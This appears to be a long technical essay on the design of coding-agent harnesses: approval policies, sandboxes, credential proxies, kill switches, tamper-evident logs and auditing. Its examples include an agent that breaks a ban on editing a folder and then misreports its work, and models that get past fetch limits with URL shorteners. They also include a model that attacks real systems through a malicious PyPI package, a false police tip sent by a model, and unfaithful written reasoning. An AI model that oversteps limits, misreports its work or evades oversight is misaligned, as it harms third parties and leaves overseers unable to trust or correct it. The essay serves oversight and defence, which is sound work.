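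The benchmark had 50 tasks, so scores of 2% and 12% mean one and six tasks solved. If both harnesses were equally good, a gap at least that wide would still occur by chance about one time in nine. The ranking of the harnesses also depended on the model. With GPT-5.1, OpenCode solved three tasks, Cursor one and Codex none. The benchmark's tests searched the text of each agent's changes for expected edits and never compiled or ran the app, so a working solution could fail and a broken one could pass. Gertler and colleagues add that the comparison didn't give the harnesses equal computation. The comparison is reasonable evidence that results depend on the pairing of model and harness, but the sixfold gap is not a reliable estimate of the size of the effect.

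Across many benchmarks, the choice of model matters more than the choice of harness. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) fitted a statistical model that assigned each language model and each harness a separate effect on the score. The estimated effects of the best and worst language models differed by 0.451, and those of the best and worst harnesses by 0.087, about a fifth as much. This method assumes a harness has the same effect on every model, so it can't show whether a harness helps one model and hinders another.

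*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and the much simpler mini-SWE-agent, and found that the best-performing harness depended on the model. A lead on one set of tasks also didn't carry over to another. One shortfall seemed to come from a limit on the length of a single reply, which a developer can easily change. Costs differed more consistently. The most expensive harness cost less than 10% more than the cheapest for some models, and three to four times as much for others.

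### Stronger models and longer tasks

The most controlled experiments used open models well behind the strongest current ones, and there is some evidence that a capable model depends less on its harness. Before his main experiment, Lewis ran GPT-5.5 on all 500 SWE-Bench Verified tasks with an untreated version of Yuj and with mini-SWE-agent, and the outcomes matched on 87.6% of tasks. Some of the remaining differences were probably due to chance.

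*Harness-Bench* (2026) compared ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks. Stronger models varied less between harnesses when performance was measured by how often they earned at least 80% of a task's credit (correlation −0.73), but strength and variation were almost unrelated when only full credit counted (+0.16). A strong model may get most of a task right in any harness and still depend on the harness for the last part, which in coding could be an updated caller or a final test run.

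For context management, the relationship between task length and window size should carry over. A model with a million-token window doesn't need context management for a bug report that takes 100,000 tokens. If the history grows to several million tokens, the agent is in the same position as the 550B model with a 32,000-token window, and the run will stop without context management. These experiments don't establish which method works best after dozens of compactions.

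The results for tools and planning probably carry over in direction, though not in size. The strongest current models can probably manage well with a shell and no required plan. For these models, the main reasons to use typed tools are the checks and records the tools allow, because the tools may raise success only slightly or even lower it.

Duration is a bigger gap in the evidence. Lewis stopped each attempt after eight minutes, and Ben Sghaier and colleagues stopped each run after ten. Zou and colleagues describe their tasks as long-horizon, but runs with StateHarness averaged six minutes on the bug chains and nine on the refactoring chains. Ma and colleagues came closest to long unattended work, allowing up to 25 rounds with up to 30 minutes for the executor in each. In a run of a few minutes, the harness rarely has to handle an update, an expired login or an overnight wait for approval.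 Short benchmarks also don't reproduce failures like the connection errors that OpenHands had in production, so they probably understate how much a durable log and careful recovery matter over many hours.

### Whether people can follow the run

Nearly all of these experiments measured success and cost, but Gertler and colleagues cite one that measured safety. In a preliminary test, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into systems outside their task could fall by more than a factor of 100 when it replaced its research set-up with the harness and system prompt it uses in products. This is only one test, but if the result holds up, a harness can affect an agent's conduct far more than its success rate.

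None of the harness experiments measured whether a person could work out afterwards what the agent had done. A success rate is a poor substitute, because successful runs can still have a poor process, such as blind retries or missing checks. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) cites an analysis by Sahoo and colleagues that found a poor process in 10.7% of successful runs. The paper's own experiment measures whether giving a separate review agent the record of a run helps it find defects, but doesn't test human reviewers.

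The closest study of human reviewers is *AgentStepper* (2026), which evaluates a tool for debugging coding agents. Twelve computer science students, half of them doctoral candidates, took part. In one task they studied the record of a partly successful run and answered questions about the agent's behaviour. In two others they looked for bugs in the agents themselves. With so few participants and only one comprehension task, the study could detect only large differences.

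*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) tested how well people understood code they had produced with an AI system. One group used an agent that wrote the code, and the other used a chatbot but wrote the code themselves. Among those with the agent, novices submitted code as accurate as the experts' but understood it less well. People who automatically accepted the agent's changes also understood the code less well. These participants were present throughout the work, so a reviewer who sees only the finished change may well understand even less, though the study didn't test this.

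*Information Needs in Code Review* (2026) argues that raw records are often too long to use in a review and that software should extract what the reviewer needs. The extract should separate the agent's claims from the recorded output and show whether a passing test belonged to the project or was written by the agent. *StateM* (2026) instead uses a harness that follows an explicit list of states and conditions for moving between them, which the agent and a human supervisor can both read and edit. The harness reached 95.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but that score doesn't measure whether supervisors understood the runs better.

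Researchers could test legibility directly by having two harnesses run the same model on the date-parsing task and giving each harness's record to a different group of reviewers. They would ask the reviewers which command changed the migration and whether the ban was still in the prompt at that step. The share of correct answers and the time reviewers took would measure legibility, just as solved tasks measure reliability.

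## How people approve, limit and stop an agent's actions

A good record can show how a bad migration edit happened, but to stop the migration from running, a person or a rule has to intervene while the agent is working. The loop allows intervention at several points.

| When | Possible action | In the date-parsing task | What it doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a call runs | Allow it, ask a person or deny it | The developer refuses a proposed migration edit | Whatever an approved command does once it starts |
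| While a call runs | Sandbox limits and timeouts | The operating system blocks a script's write to the migrations folder | Harmful actions inside the limits |
| Between steps | Pause the agent or redirect it | The developer tells the agent to change only the parser | Calls that have already run |
| Across sessions | Revoke credentials or halt every job | An administrator withdraws access to the live database | Changes already made there |

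### Separating the risk rating from the decision

In OpenHands, Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues separate the code that rates a call's risk from the code that determines whether a user must approve it. Before a call runs, a SecurityAnalyzer rates its risk as low, medium, high or unknown. A ConfirmationPolicy then uses the rating and the call's details to determine whether approval is required. If it is, the agent stops in a state called WAITING_FOR_CONFIRMATION until the user answers.

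If the developer refuses an edit to a migration, the refusal goes into the log, so an auditor can see the attempt even though the file never changed. The model also receives the refusal as the result of its tool call and can try something safer.

Because the stages are separate, a developer can change the policy without changing the tools or the analyzer. In the date-parsing task, the policy could require approval for every edit in the migrations folder, whatever its rating, and let searches run without approval. If a harmful edit ran without approval, its logged rating can also help the developer tell whether the analyzer rated the risk too low or the policy allowed an edit rated high-risk.

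The built-in analyzer adds a `security_risk` field to each tool call, and the language model fills in the rating as it writes the call. This adds little computation, but the rating is least reliable when the model has misunderstood the task. If compaction has removed the ban on migration edits, the model has little basis for rating a one-line change to a date format as high risk. The built-in policy's default threshold for approval is a high rating, so the edit would go ahead without approval. A policy that checks the file path avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the model's rating.

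### Approval modes in Codex and Claude Code

Codex has one setting for what commands can do and another for when it must ask. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* calls them the sandbox mode and the approval policy. OpenAI lists three common policies:

- `untrusted`: Codex asks before running any command outside a trusted set.
- `on-request`: Codex works freely inside the sandbox and asks when it needs to go beyond it.
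- `never`: Codex doesn't ask, so the sandbox is the main limit.

For a folder under version control, OpenAI recommends `on-request` with write access to the project. Codex then edits files and runs commands there without asking, but needs approval to edit files elsewhere or use the network.

Claude Code used to ask before every file write and shell command, so a user couldn't start a large task and walk away, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges. Since August 2026, new sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans have started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator has chosen another default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the order of its checks. File reads and searches run immediately, as does anything the user's own narrow rules allow. Edits inside the project also run without review, because the user can inspect them later through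 version control. All other actions, including shell commands, go to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to block them.

With either default, the agent could use its editing tool on a migration without asking for approval, because the migrations folder is inside the project. Inspecting the change afterwards may be too late, so the developer has to add a rule for that folder or make it read-only.

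### Letting another model decide

Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the classifier toward approval, and tool results because they may contain planted instructions. In OpenHands, by contrast, the model that proposes an action also rates it.

The classifier works in two stages. A quick filter gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags a call, the model considers the same evidence again with written reasoning. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the second stage reduced the share of harmless calls blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. At that rate, an agent making 500 harmless calls would have about two blocked.

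The second stage also increased the number of dangerous actions that got through. Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of them, and the two stages together missed 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the two stages could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user's request as permission for it. For example, it might treat a request to clean up a pull request as permission to overwrite the branch's history.

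The agent receives each refusal with a reason and usually looks for another way to do the work. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user. If it is running without a user interface, it ends the process instead.

Codex also offers an automatic reviewer, but it considers only requests that already need approval, such as a request to leave the sandbox. It denies critical-risk actions and allows high-risk ones only if the user has given enough authorisation and no rule forbids them. If the reviewer fails or runs out of time, the action does not run, so a fault in the reviewer can hold up legitimate work.

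### How often to ask

Every approval prompt gives a person a chance to prevent harm and creates a record of who permitted the action. But people stop reading prompts when there are too many.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, compared with Anthropic's earlier figure of 93%. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who were each shown a clearly dangerous command in one prompt partway through a coding session. Approving the prompt would not run anything dangerous.

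The testers refused 13.6% of the commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of them. Testers caught about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, and the testers blocked six that the classifier had allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), compared with 937 (89.0%) for the classifier alone.

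Anthropic sells the product that did better. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and a developer whose own database is at risk may well read more carefully. Some evidence does come from real use. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users choose their mode and the flagged sessions aren't a random sample, so the difference may partly reflect who uses each mode and for what.

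Frequent prompts also lead people to switch them off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule to approve some shell commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. A harness that prompts for approval of every action can therefore result in less human review than one that prompts occasionally.

People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. This shows that they aren't approving plans by habit, but it doesn't measure how well they notice danger, since someone may reject a plan because they prefer a different design.

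Constant prompts also slow agents down. OpenAI argues that a team of agents can't stop every few minutes to wait for permission to visit a web page. If too many routine actions need review, OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises changing the sandbox's limits first, for example by giving the agent a scratch folder it can write to. For the date-parsing task, it makes sense to let the agent search, edit and test freely in a sandbox, and to have it ask only about the migrations folder. A developer who gets one prompt in an afternoon will probably read it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, and describes auto mode as arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully checks each action.

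### Why a sandbox is binding

A sandbox, unlike an instruction in a prompt, determines what happens when an action runs. A program has to go through the operating system to write to a file, and the operating system can block the write regardless of what the prompt contained or how the model interpreted it.

Codex sandboxes commands with the operating system's own mechanisms, including Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap with seccomp on Linux. On a developer's machine, commands have no network access by default and can write only to the project and temporary folders. Within the project, Codex keeps the `.git` folder and its own settings folder read-only, so the agent can't rewrite the project's history with an ordinary command inside the sandbox.

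A developer could protect the migrations folder, which is writable by default, in the same way by running the agent in a container where that folder is mounted read-only. The shell command that replaces the old date format throughout the project would then fail on any migration, even though the command doesn't include the folder's name.

Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox covers only its own shell tool. The agent's shell may therefore have no network access while a database tool connected over MCP can still change live data. Codex does require approval for any MCP call to a tool marked as destructive, even if the tool is also marked as read-only. But the tool's developer writes those labels, and they may be wrong or missing. Giving the database tool a read-only account is safer, because the database then enforces the limit.

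Timeouts limit how long a command can run. Codex's shell tool has a timeout field that the model can set, so the harness also needs its own maximum. Microsoft's *Agent Harness in Agent Framework* (2026) includes two sample shell tools with a 30-second limit. The Python version kills the shell at the limit, although programs that the shell started may keep running. The .NET version has no code to kill the process, so a slow command continues. A harness that stops waiting without killing the process could log a timeout while a script is still changing files.

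### Keeping credentials away from generated code

A sandbox protects little if it contains the passwords and access tokens for everything outside it. In the first design of Managed Agents, the code that Claude wrote ran in the same container as the credentials. An attacker who planted instructions in something the model read, a technique called prompt injection, might have obtained those credentials and used them to start other sessions.

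Anthropic put the tokens out of the sandbox's reach. It chose this over limiting what each token allowed because it judged that limits would depend on guesses about what a model can't do with a limited token, and those guesses become less safe as models improve. For Git, the setup process uses a token to copy the repository and configures the connection so that the agent can push and pull without handling the token. For MCP tools, the tokens stay in a vault outside the sandbox. Claude's call goes to a proxy with a token that identifies the session, and the proxy fetches the right credential from the vault and calls the outside service. The harness never receives the credential either.

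Keeping credentials in one place also makes them easier to revoke. An administrator can withdraw access at the vault without finding copies in dozens of containers. The agent can still misuse the access it has, for example by pushing a bad migration through its connection, so permission rules remain necessary.

Codex's cloud version makes secrets available while it sets up the environment and removes them before the agent starts. This is simpler than a proxy but doesn't suit a task that needs a login partway through. OpenHands gives a secret to a command that refers to it by name, then replaces the secret's value in the output with a fixed mask. This keeps the secret out of the prompt and the log, but the command still receives the real value. OpenHands also lets an administrator replace a secret during a session without restarting the agent, which is useful when a run outlasts its credentials.

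### Pausing and redirecting

An agent may head in the wrong direction without doing anything forbidden. If it finds the old date format in other files and starts changing all of them, the developer may want to step in before it reaches the migrations. In OpenHands, pausing saves the session's state and adds a PauseEvent to the log. The developer can then send a new instruction and resume from the same point.

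OpenHands advances one step at a time, so the natural place for a pause is between steps. Stopping a command that is already running requires a separate instruction. The model doesn't receive the PauseEvent, so nothing prompts it to change its approach when it resumes unless the developer also sends a message.

The developer can also change the confirmation policy during a session. For example, after the agent's first attempt on a migration, the developer could require approval for all edits outside `src/dates.py`, then relax the rule when the parser is done. Other people may change the project during a long pause, so before resuming, the harness should compare the files with the last recorded version and tell the model about any differences.

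### Halting a job from outside

If something goes wrong in many sessions at once, pausing them one by one is too slow. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes how the company contains its most advanced models. One measure is a central system that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that this system tracks model use across the company's research infrastructure, including training, evaluation and data processing.

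The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) describes how Control Room stops a job. A monitoring system sends Control Room the job's identifier. The next time the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request. This can be delayed by up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores recent permission checks. OpenAI is working to remove the delay.

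A Japanese report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), adds that the halt works even if a researcher's own program has no way to stop. This is the design's main strength, because the harness can't continue the loop without a model, even if it has bugs or caused the problem itself.

If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the requests it governs are refused until it works again. An outage could therefore stop all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, but OpenAI accepts lower reliability in exchange for control. Control Room covers OpenAI's research, so a developer who runs Codex on a laptop still needs a way to stop it locally.

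The 35 seconds start with the order to halt, and deciding to give that order can take much longer. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access during training. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the job stopped only about two and a half hours after that. Carrying out the halt faster would have saved little of that time. Letting the monitor pause the job immediately, with a person then deciding whether to resume it, would have saved much more, but such a rule would also cause some unnecessary pauses.

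Stopping the model's output also leaves a good deal still going on. Suppose the agent has started a migration against the live database when the halt arrives. The model can't request anything else, but the migration continues. So do any background programs that earlier commands started. A request already on its way to another service may still take effect, and credentials remain valid until someone revokes them. A complete halt needs several actions:

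1. Refuse further model calls.
2. Stop the processes in the sandbox, including those in the background, and keep its disk for investigation.
3. Revoke the session's credentials.
4. Check each call that has no recorded result against the service it used, and log the findings.

Killing a process halfway through a migration can leave the database in a worse state than letting the migration finish, unless the database can undo partial changes. A team should decide in advance which operations may finish after someone halts the agent.

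### What an approval record needs

An entry that contains only "approved" is of little use six weeks later. If the developer allows one migration edit in the date-parsing task, the harness could log this:

```
approval  call          call_61
          tool          edit_file
          shown         path      migrations/0042_dates.py
                        old_text  %m/%d/%Y
                        new_text  %d/%m/%Y
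          file_version  fingerprint of the file when shown
          answer        approved, for one use
          decided_by    user: the developer's account
          asked_at      2026-12-03 14:02:10 UTC
          answered_at   2026-12-03 14:02:55 UTC
          policy        migrations-ask, version 7
          risk_rating   low, from the agent's model
```

A person who approves a tool call agrees to its exact arguments. A prompt such as "Allow the agent to edit a file?" could cover any edit, but typed fields make it easy to show the specific one. Microsoft's Python sample prints the tool's name and arguments, then builds the person's answer from that request, so the answer applies only to that call. The harness should run the call with exactly those arguments and ask again if they change, or if the file has changed since the developer saw the edit. For a shell command, the text alone may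 not be enough, because the same command can affect different files an hour later.

The `decided_by` field has to distinguish a person from a rule or a model. Microsoft's .NET sample, for example, demonstrates the approval flow with code that approves every request. If a developer copied it unchanged, the log could fill with approvals that no person had given. When a model makes the decision, the record should also identify the model's version and instructions.

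Logging both when a request was shown and when the person answered it is more useful than logging only one of those times. The gap shows how long the person had to read the request, and an approval after half a second is weak evidence that anyone read it. An auditor can also use the time of the answer to confirm that permission came before the action.

An auditor can use the policy version to see which rule applied at the time. If the team banned all migration edits a week later, the developer's approval would look like a violation, although it was legitimate under version 7. A name such as "default policy" isn't enough to identify the rule, because defaults change with updates.

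Codex can export part of this record. Its telemetry includes an event for each tool decision, which shows whether the call was approved or denied and whether the decision came from the configuration or the user. Another event, at the start of a conversation, contains the sandbox and approval settings. OpenAI keeps this kind of telemetry on its own use of Codex to explain what its agents did. For customers, the export is off by default, and users' prompts are redacted unless the customer chooses to include them. A team that wants to know who approved a migration edit has to turn on the export before the session begins.

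## What an auditor can and cannot establish from the records

Six weeks after the date-parsing session, a database administrator notices that `migrations/0042_dates.py` contains the new date format. The developer had told the agent to leave that folder alone, and the agent's final message was "Date parser fixed. All tests pass. Migrations untouched." An auditor has to find out which call changed the file, whether the prompt still contained the instruction, who allowed the change and whether the final message was true.

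### Four questions about one changed file

The auditor should first find the call that changed the migration, because the other questions depend on knowing the step. If the harness compared the project's files before and after every call, searching those comparisons for the migration leads to step 61, where a shell command replaced the old date format throughout the project. Searching the commands for the word "migrations" would have missed this call.

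Without the comparisons, the auditor can take a saved copy of the project from before step 61 and run the command on it in isolation. If the result matches the changed migration exactly, the command very probably made the change, although a colleague could have made the same one-line edit by hand. The source of the edit is easier to establish with an agent like Ark, which has no shell or editing tool. As Valente describes it, Ark can list, read and search files and run the tests, and it proposes all its changes in a single patch at the end. The migration edit would have to be in that patch, unless one of the tests had written to the folder.

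To find out whether the prompt at step 61 contained the instruction banning the edit, the auditor needs the full request for that step, or the message history together with every change to the working view. If a summary written just before that step left the instruction out, the developer should fix the harness's compaction. If the prompt did contain the instruction, the developer needs a rule that blocks the edit.

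An auditor may find that the log has no approval for a shell command that ran inside the sandbox, and that the saved policy allowed all such commands to run without asking. The auditor can then conclude that a rule permitted the command and nobody reviewed it, but only if the harness logs every approval. If it logs only refusals, someone may have approved the command without leaving a record.

The agent made three claims in its final message. The log contains a passing run of the date test after step 61, which supports the first. It contains no run of the full test suite, so the agent had no basis for writing "All tests pass", even if a later run on the same files shows that they do. The third claim is false, but the agent may have had no evidence against it, since the command printed nothing. If the agent had run "git status" afterwards and the output had listed the migration, the claim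 would be much harder to excuse.

The table applies the six tests of auditability to each question.

| Test | Was the ban in the prompt? | Which call changed the file? | Who allowed it? | Was the final message true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The log has every request, or every message and change to the view | It has every call and the files each one changed | It has approvals, refusals and decisions made by rules | It has the message and every test run |
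| Legibility | The auditor can display the prompt for step 61 | The auditor can search by file name | The command appears beside the files it affected | Each claim appears beside the result that supports it |
| Attribution | The log identifies the model that wrote the summary | The changed file links to one call | The log names a person or a rule's version | The log separates the project's tests from the agent's own |
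| Integrity | Nobody can add the ban to an old prompt | The agent can't alter the file comparisons | The developer can't add an approval later | The agent can't alter the test output |
| Reproducibility | The auditor can rebuild the prompt | The auditor can run the command on saved files | The auditor can apply the saved policy to the call | The auditor can rerun the tests on saved files |
| Timely review | Someone learns that a summary dropped an instruction | Someone learns at once that the folder changed | A person sees the command before it runs | Someone checks the claims before accepting the work |

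In this case, a good log would pass the first five tests but fail the last, because nobody looked at the evidence for six weeks.

### Gaps in the log

A real log would probably lack some of this evidence. The auditor can sometimes find a substitute elsewhere.

| Gap | What the auditor can't establish | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Effects inside a shell script | Which files the script changed | File comparisons from before and after the call |
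| Background processes | Which program changed a file | The operating system's record of file writes |
| Outside tools that the harness doesn't log | What the tool did with a request | The records of the service it changed |
| Truncated output | Whether the missing part contained an error | A full copy saved before the cut |
| Encrypted reasoning | What reasons the model wrote down | A readable summary, if the provider returns one |
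| Summaries without the originals | What the summary left out | The provider's stored responses, if they haven't expired |

Background processes can lead an auditor to blame the wrong call. Suppose the agent starts a program at step 40 that reformats files whenever they change, and the program rewrites a migration file between steps 60 and 61. If the harness compares files only once per step, the change appears to come from step 61. Comparing files before and after each call shows that the file changed while no call was running, but not whether the program or the developer changed it. Linux's audit system can record which process opened the file for writing, if it is set to watch the folder.

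A log field can also be accurate but omit the fact an auditor needs. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists cases in which Claude used URL-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. A log of the requested addresses would contain only the short links. The harness needs to record the final address after any redirects and apply its rules to that address too.

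Truncated output is more misleading than encrypted reasoning, because an encrypted item is obviously unreadable, while a test log cut off before the list of failures can look like a successful run. Running the tests again may recover the missing part, but only if the files, installed packages and any outside services are the same as in the original run.

### Written reasons and actual causes

Suppose the log contains readable reasoning from step 61, where the model wrote that the old format was causing the failure and that it would replace that format everywhere. This is useful evidence about the decision. But the model generated this reasoning, just as it generated the tool call, and the reasoning may leave out something that affected the choice.

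In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often a model's written reasoning leaves out something that changed its answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. In the rest, a reader would have found an argument for the answer but no mention of the hint.

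A 2026 case involves a much longer run. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's live database.

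The transcript of that run covers nearly 1,900 actions. Anthropic could establish from it what the model did, in what order, and what information it had received before each action. The model repeatedly described the internet as a simulation in its reasoning, and in July Anthropic concluded that the model had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise. Anthropic withdrew that conclusion in September, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

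Several experiments weakened the original explanation. Anthropic showed each tool result from the run, without the surrounding history, to separate instances of Mythos 5, which classified 79% of the results as signs of a real system. During the run, the model's reasoning clearly contained that conclusion for only about 1% of its actions.

Anthropic also restarted the model from the point where it was about to commit to the PyPI plan, and edited the previous tool result to make the internet look more real. The model then wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of attempts, up from about 11%. It still went ahead about 45% of the time, as it had without the edit. If the model had been going ahead because it believed it was in a simulation, it should have done so less often after the edit.

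The belief may still have had some effect. When Anthropic added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of attempts it looked for a simulated way to upload it. Anthropic now describes the behaviour as biased reasoning combined with recklessness. It found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone and couldn't identify a single root cause in the model's training.

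Anthropic paused the transcript at various points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems, and the answers were inconsistent. The model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers, but in 27% when the question described the answer as a private note. Almost none of its answers acknowledged a real-world impact just before the second compaction, but about 40% did just after it. An auditor who wants to question a model about step 61 should therefore use the prompt from that step, because the model may answer differently if it continues from a later summary.

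An auditor also can't tell from a single transcript how likely its outcome was. In another of the four incidents, a research model realised that its target was real and stopped. When Anthropic restarted the model from earlier points in the run, it continued the attack in most attempts, so the good outcome may have been luck.

Anthropic still trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than its other methods because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. For the migration, the auditor should use the written reason to choose what to test. One possible test is to rerun step 61 with the ban back in the prompt.

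### Who can write to the log

All of this depends on the log being intact. If the log is an ordinary file in the project, the agent can edit it with its ordinary shell. It might do so by accident, for example if its command to replace the date format also changes the log's copy of the old migration. Anthropic has also described simulated cases in which agents altered records or hid a code change. It found no attempt to conceal evidence in the four cybersecurity incidents, so deliberate tampering may be rare. Keeping the log outside the agent's workspace prevents both kinds of damage and takes little effort.

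Only the process that writes the log should be able to add to it, and nothing should be able to change an existing entry. ESAA (dos Santos Filho) follows the first part of this rule by giving the agent no write access to the event store. The orchestrator adds an event before carrying out any irreversible action. But a developer or administrator who controls the machine can still change the file.

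A hash chain can expose such a change, because each entry's fingerprint also covers the one before it. In practice, nobody can find a second text with the same fingerprint. With H for the function that computes the fingerprint, part of the chain looks like this:

```
h(60) = H( h(59), entry 60 )
h(61) = H( h(60), entry 61 )
h(62) = H( h(61), entry 62 )
```

If someone later adds an approval to entry 61, the stored fingerprint h(61) no longer matches the entry. Correcting h(61) creates a mismatch at h(62), and so on to the end of the log. But anyone who can rewrite the whole file can recalculate every fingerprint from h(61) onward in well under a second, so the chain is useful only if someone else holds a recent fingerprint.

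For example, the harness could send the latest fingerprint and the number of entries to another organisation every ten minutes. A rewritten log would then not match the copy. Neither would a log with its last 20 entries removed, even though the shorter chain is valid on its own. An edit made before the next fingerprint is sent could still go undetected.

The agent in Brady's Springdrift has something similar because its log folder is a Git repository, and Git chains commits in much the same way. The repository has periodic commits and an optional copy on another machine. The copy is important because a person with full access to the original could rewrite its history.

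A hash chain cannot reveal an event that was never logged. If a bug causes the harness to leave the shell command at step 61 out of the log, the harness calculates the next fingerprint from entry 60 and the next event it logs, and every check succeeds. Digital signatures don't help either, because they cover only the entries that exist.

An auditor can find a missing event only by comparing the log with a record from another source. If the migration's fingerprint differs between steps 60 and 62 and no logged call explains the change, something is missing. The provider's count of model calls, the Git server's list of pushes and the database's own log can also reveal gaps. These records are most useful if different people control them.

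### Privacy, secrets and deletion

A complete log contains the company's source code, any customer data the agent read, every password that a command printed, and a detailed account of how a developer works. The transcript of the PyPI incident even contains another company's working credentials, unless the harness masked them.

The safest time to remove a secret is before it enters the log. The harness can replace the value with the credential's name, so an auditor can still tell which account the agent used. But the harness can only mask secrets it recognises, and a pattern that matches known access tokens won't catch a customer's medical history in a test file.

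For most other material, a company can keep different parts of the log for different lengths of time. The times, tool names, file names, approvals and fingerprints take up little space, and the whole event log for dos Santos Filho's clinical dashboard is only about 15 kilobytes. File contents and full prompts take up far more space and reveal far more, so it makes sense to restrict access to them and delete them sooner.

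Deleting part of an entry would normally break the hash chain. The harness can avoid this by chaining a fingerprint of the content instead of the content itself:

```
h(n) = H( h(n−1), details of entry n, H(random value, content) )
```

An auditor can still verify the chain after the content has been deleted. If someone later produces a copy, the auditor can confirm that it matches the original, as long as the log still has the random value used in the fingerprint. If the fingerprint were computed from the content alone, anyone holding the fingerprint of a short secret, such as a birth date, could try every possible date until one matched. Including the random value and then deleting it along with the content prevents this, but the auditor then can't verify a copy.

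If the company had deleted contents after 30 days, the auditor could still have used the remaining details to establish which command ran and which files changed, but not whether the prompt contained the ban. A company should therefore base its retention period on how long problems take to surface. For coding agents, that probably means keeping full prompts for at least a few months when the work affects live systems.

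### Tracing standards and legal duties

Companies that run several agents will want their logs in a common format. The leading candidate is OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. It records timed operations, called spans, and organizes them into a tree called a trace. Its conventions for generative AI define spans for model calls, agent runs and tool calls, with standard names for fields such as the model, token counts and tool call identifier. As of early 2026 these conventions were still in development, so the names could change between versions.

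Message contents, tool arguments and results may be sensitive, so the conventions leave them out unless developers turn them on. With the default settings, an auditor could learn that a shell tool ran at 14:02 and took three seconds, but not what command it ran. Many tracing systems also keep only a sample of traces, which is enough for measuring speed but not for an audit, because the trace of step 61 may be missing.

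Traces help an auditor attribute actions because each span records its parent. Brady's log has a similar tree, which links each model call, tool run and safety decision to the request that started it. When several agents work at once, a tree is much easier to follow than a flat list of events. It is sensible to send traces to the usual monitoring system and keep the full session log separately, with the same identifiers in both.

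Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and the organisations that use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. European data-protection law forbids keeping personal data for longer than necessary, so a company also needs a reason for how long it keeps logs that contain such data.

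A coding agent isn't normally a high-risk system. The Act reserves that category mainly for safety components of regulated products and for listed uses in areas such as hiring, education, credit, policing and critical infrastructure, and ordinary software development isn't listed. An agent could qualify if a company also used it to evaluate its developers' performance, or as a safety component in running a power grid. If the agent only writes code for a high-risk product, the logging duty applies to that product.

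The Act as passed in 2024 set a starting date of August 2, 2026 for the listed uses and August 2, 2027 for regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 at the latest. A company that may be covered should check the amended text before relying on either set of dates. For most coding agents, the pressure to keep good logs will come from customers, contracts and the company's own need to investigate mistakes.

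### The false police tip

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account. In an automated test, the model had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about a murder and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page.

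The surviving records answer most of the same questions as in the migration audit. The instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal details, buying anything or making destructive submissions, but they "did not rule out form submissions". The call that did the damage submitted the form. The tip was clearly false, because the page did not describe a suspect for anyone to match. It is harder to establish why the model wrote the tip, for the same reasons as in the PyPI case.

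According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic notified them on October 7. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that the site had never forwarded it. Their findings confirm that the tip arrived and that no investigator acted on it, neither of which Anthropic could have established from its own logs.

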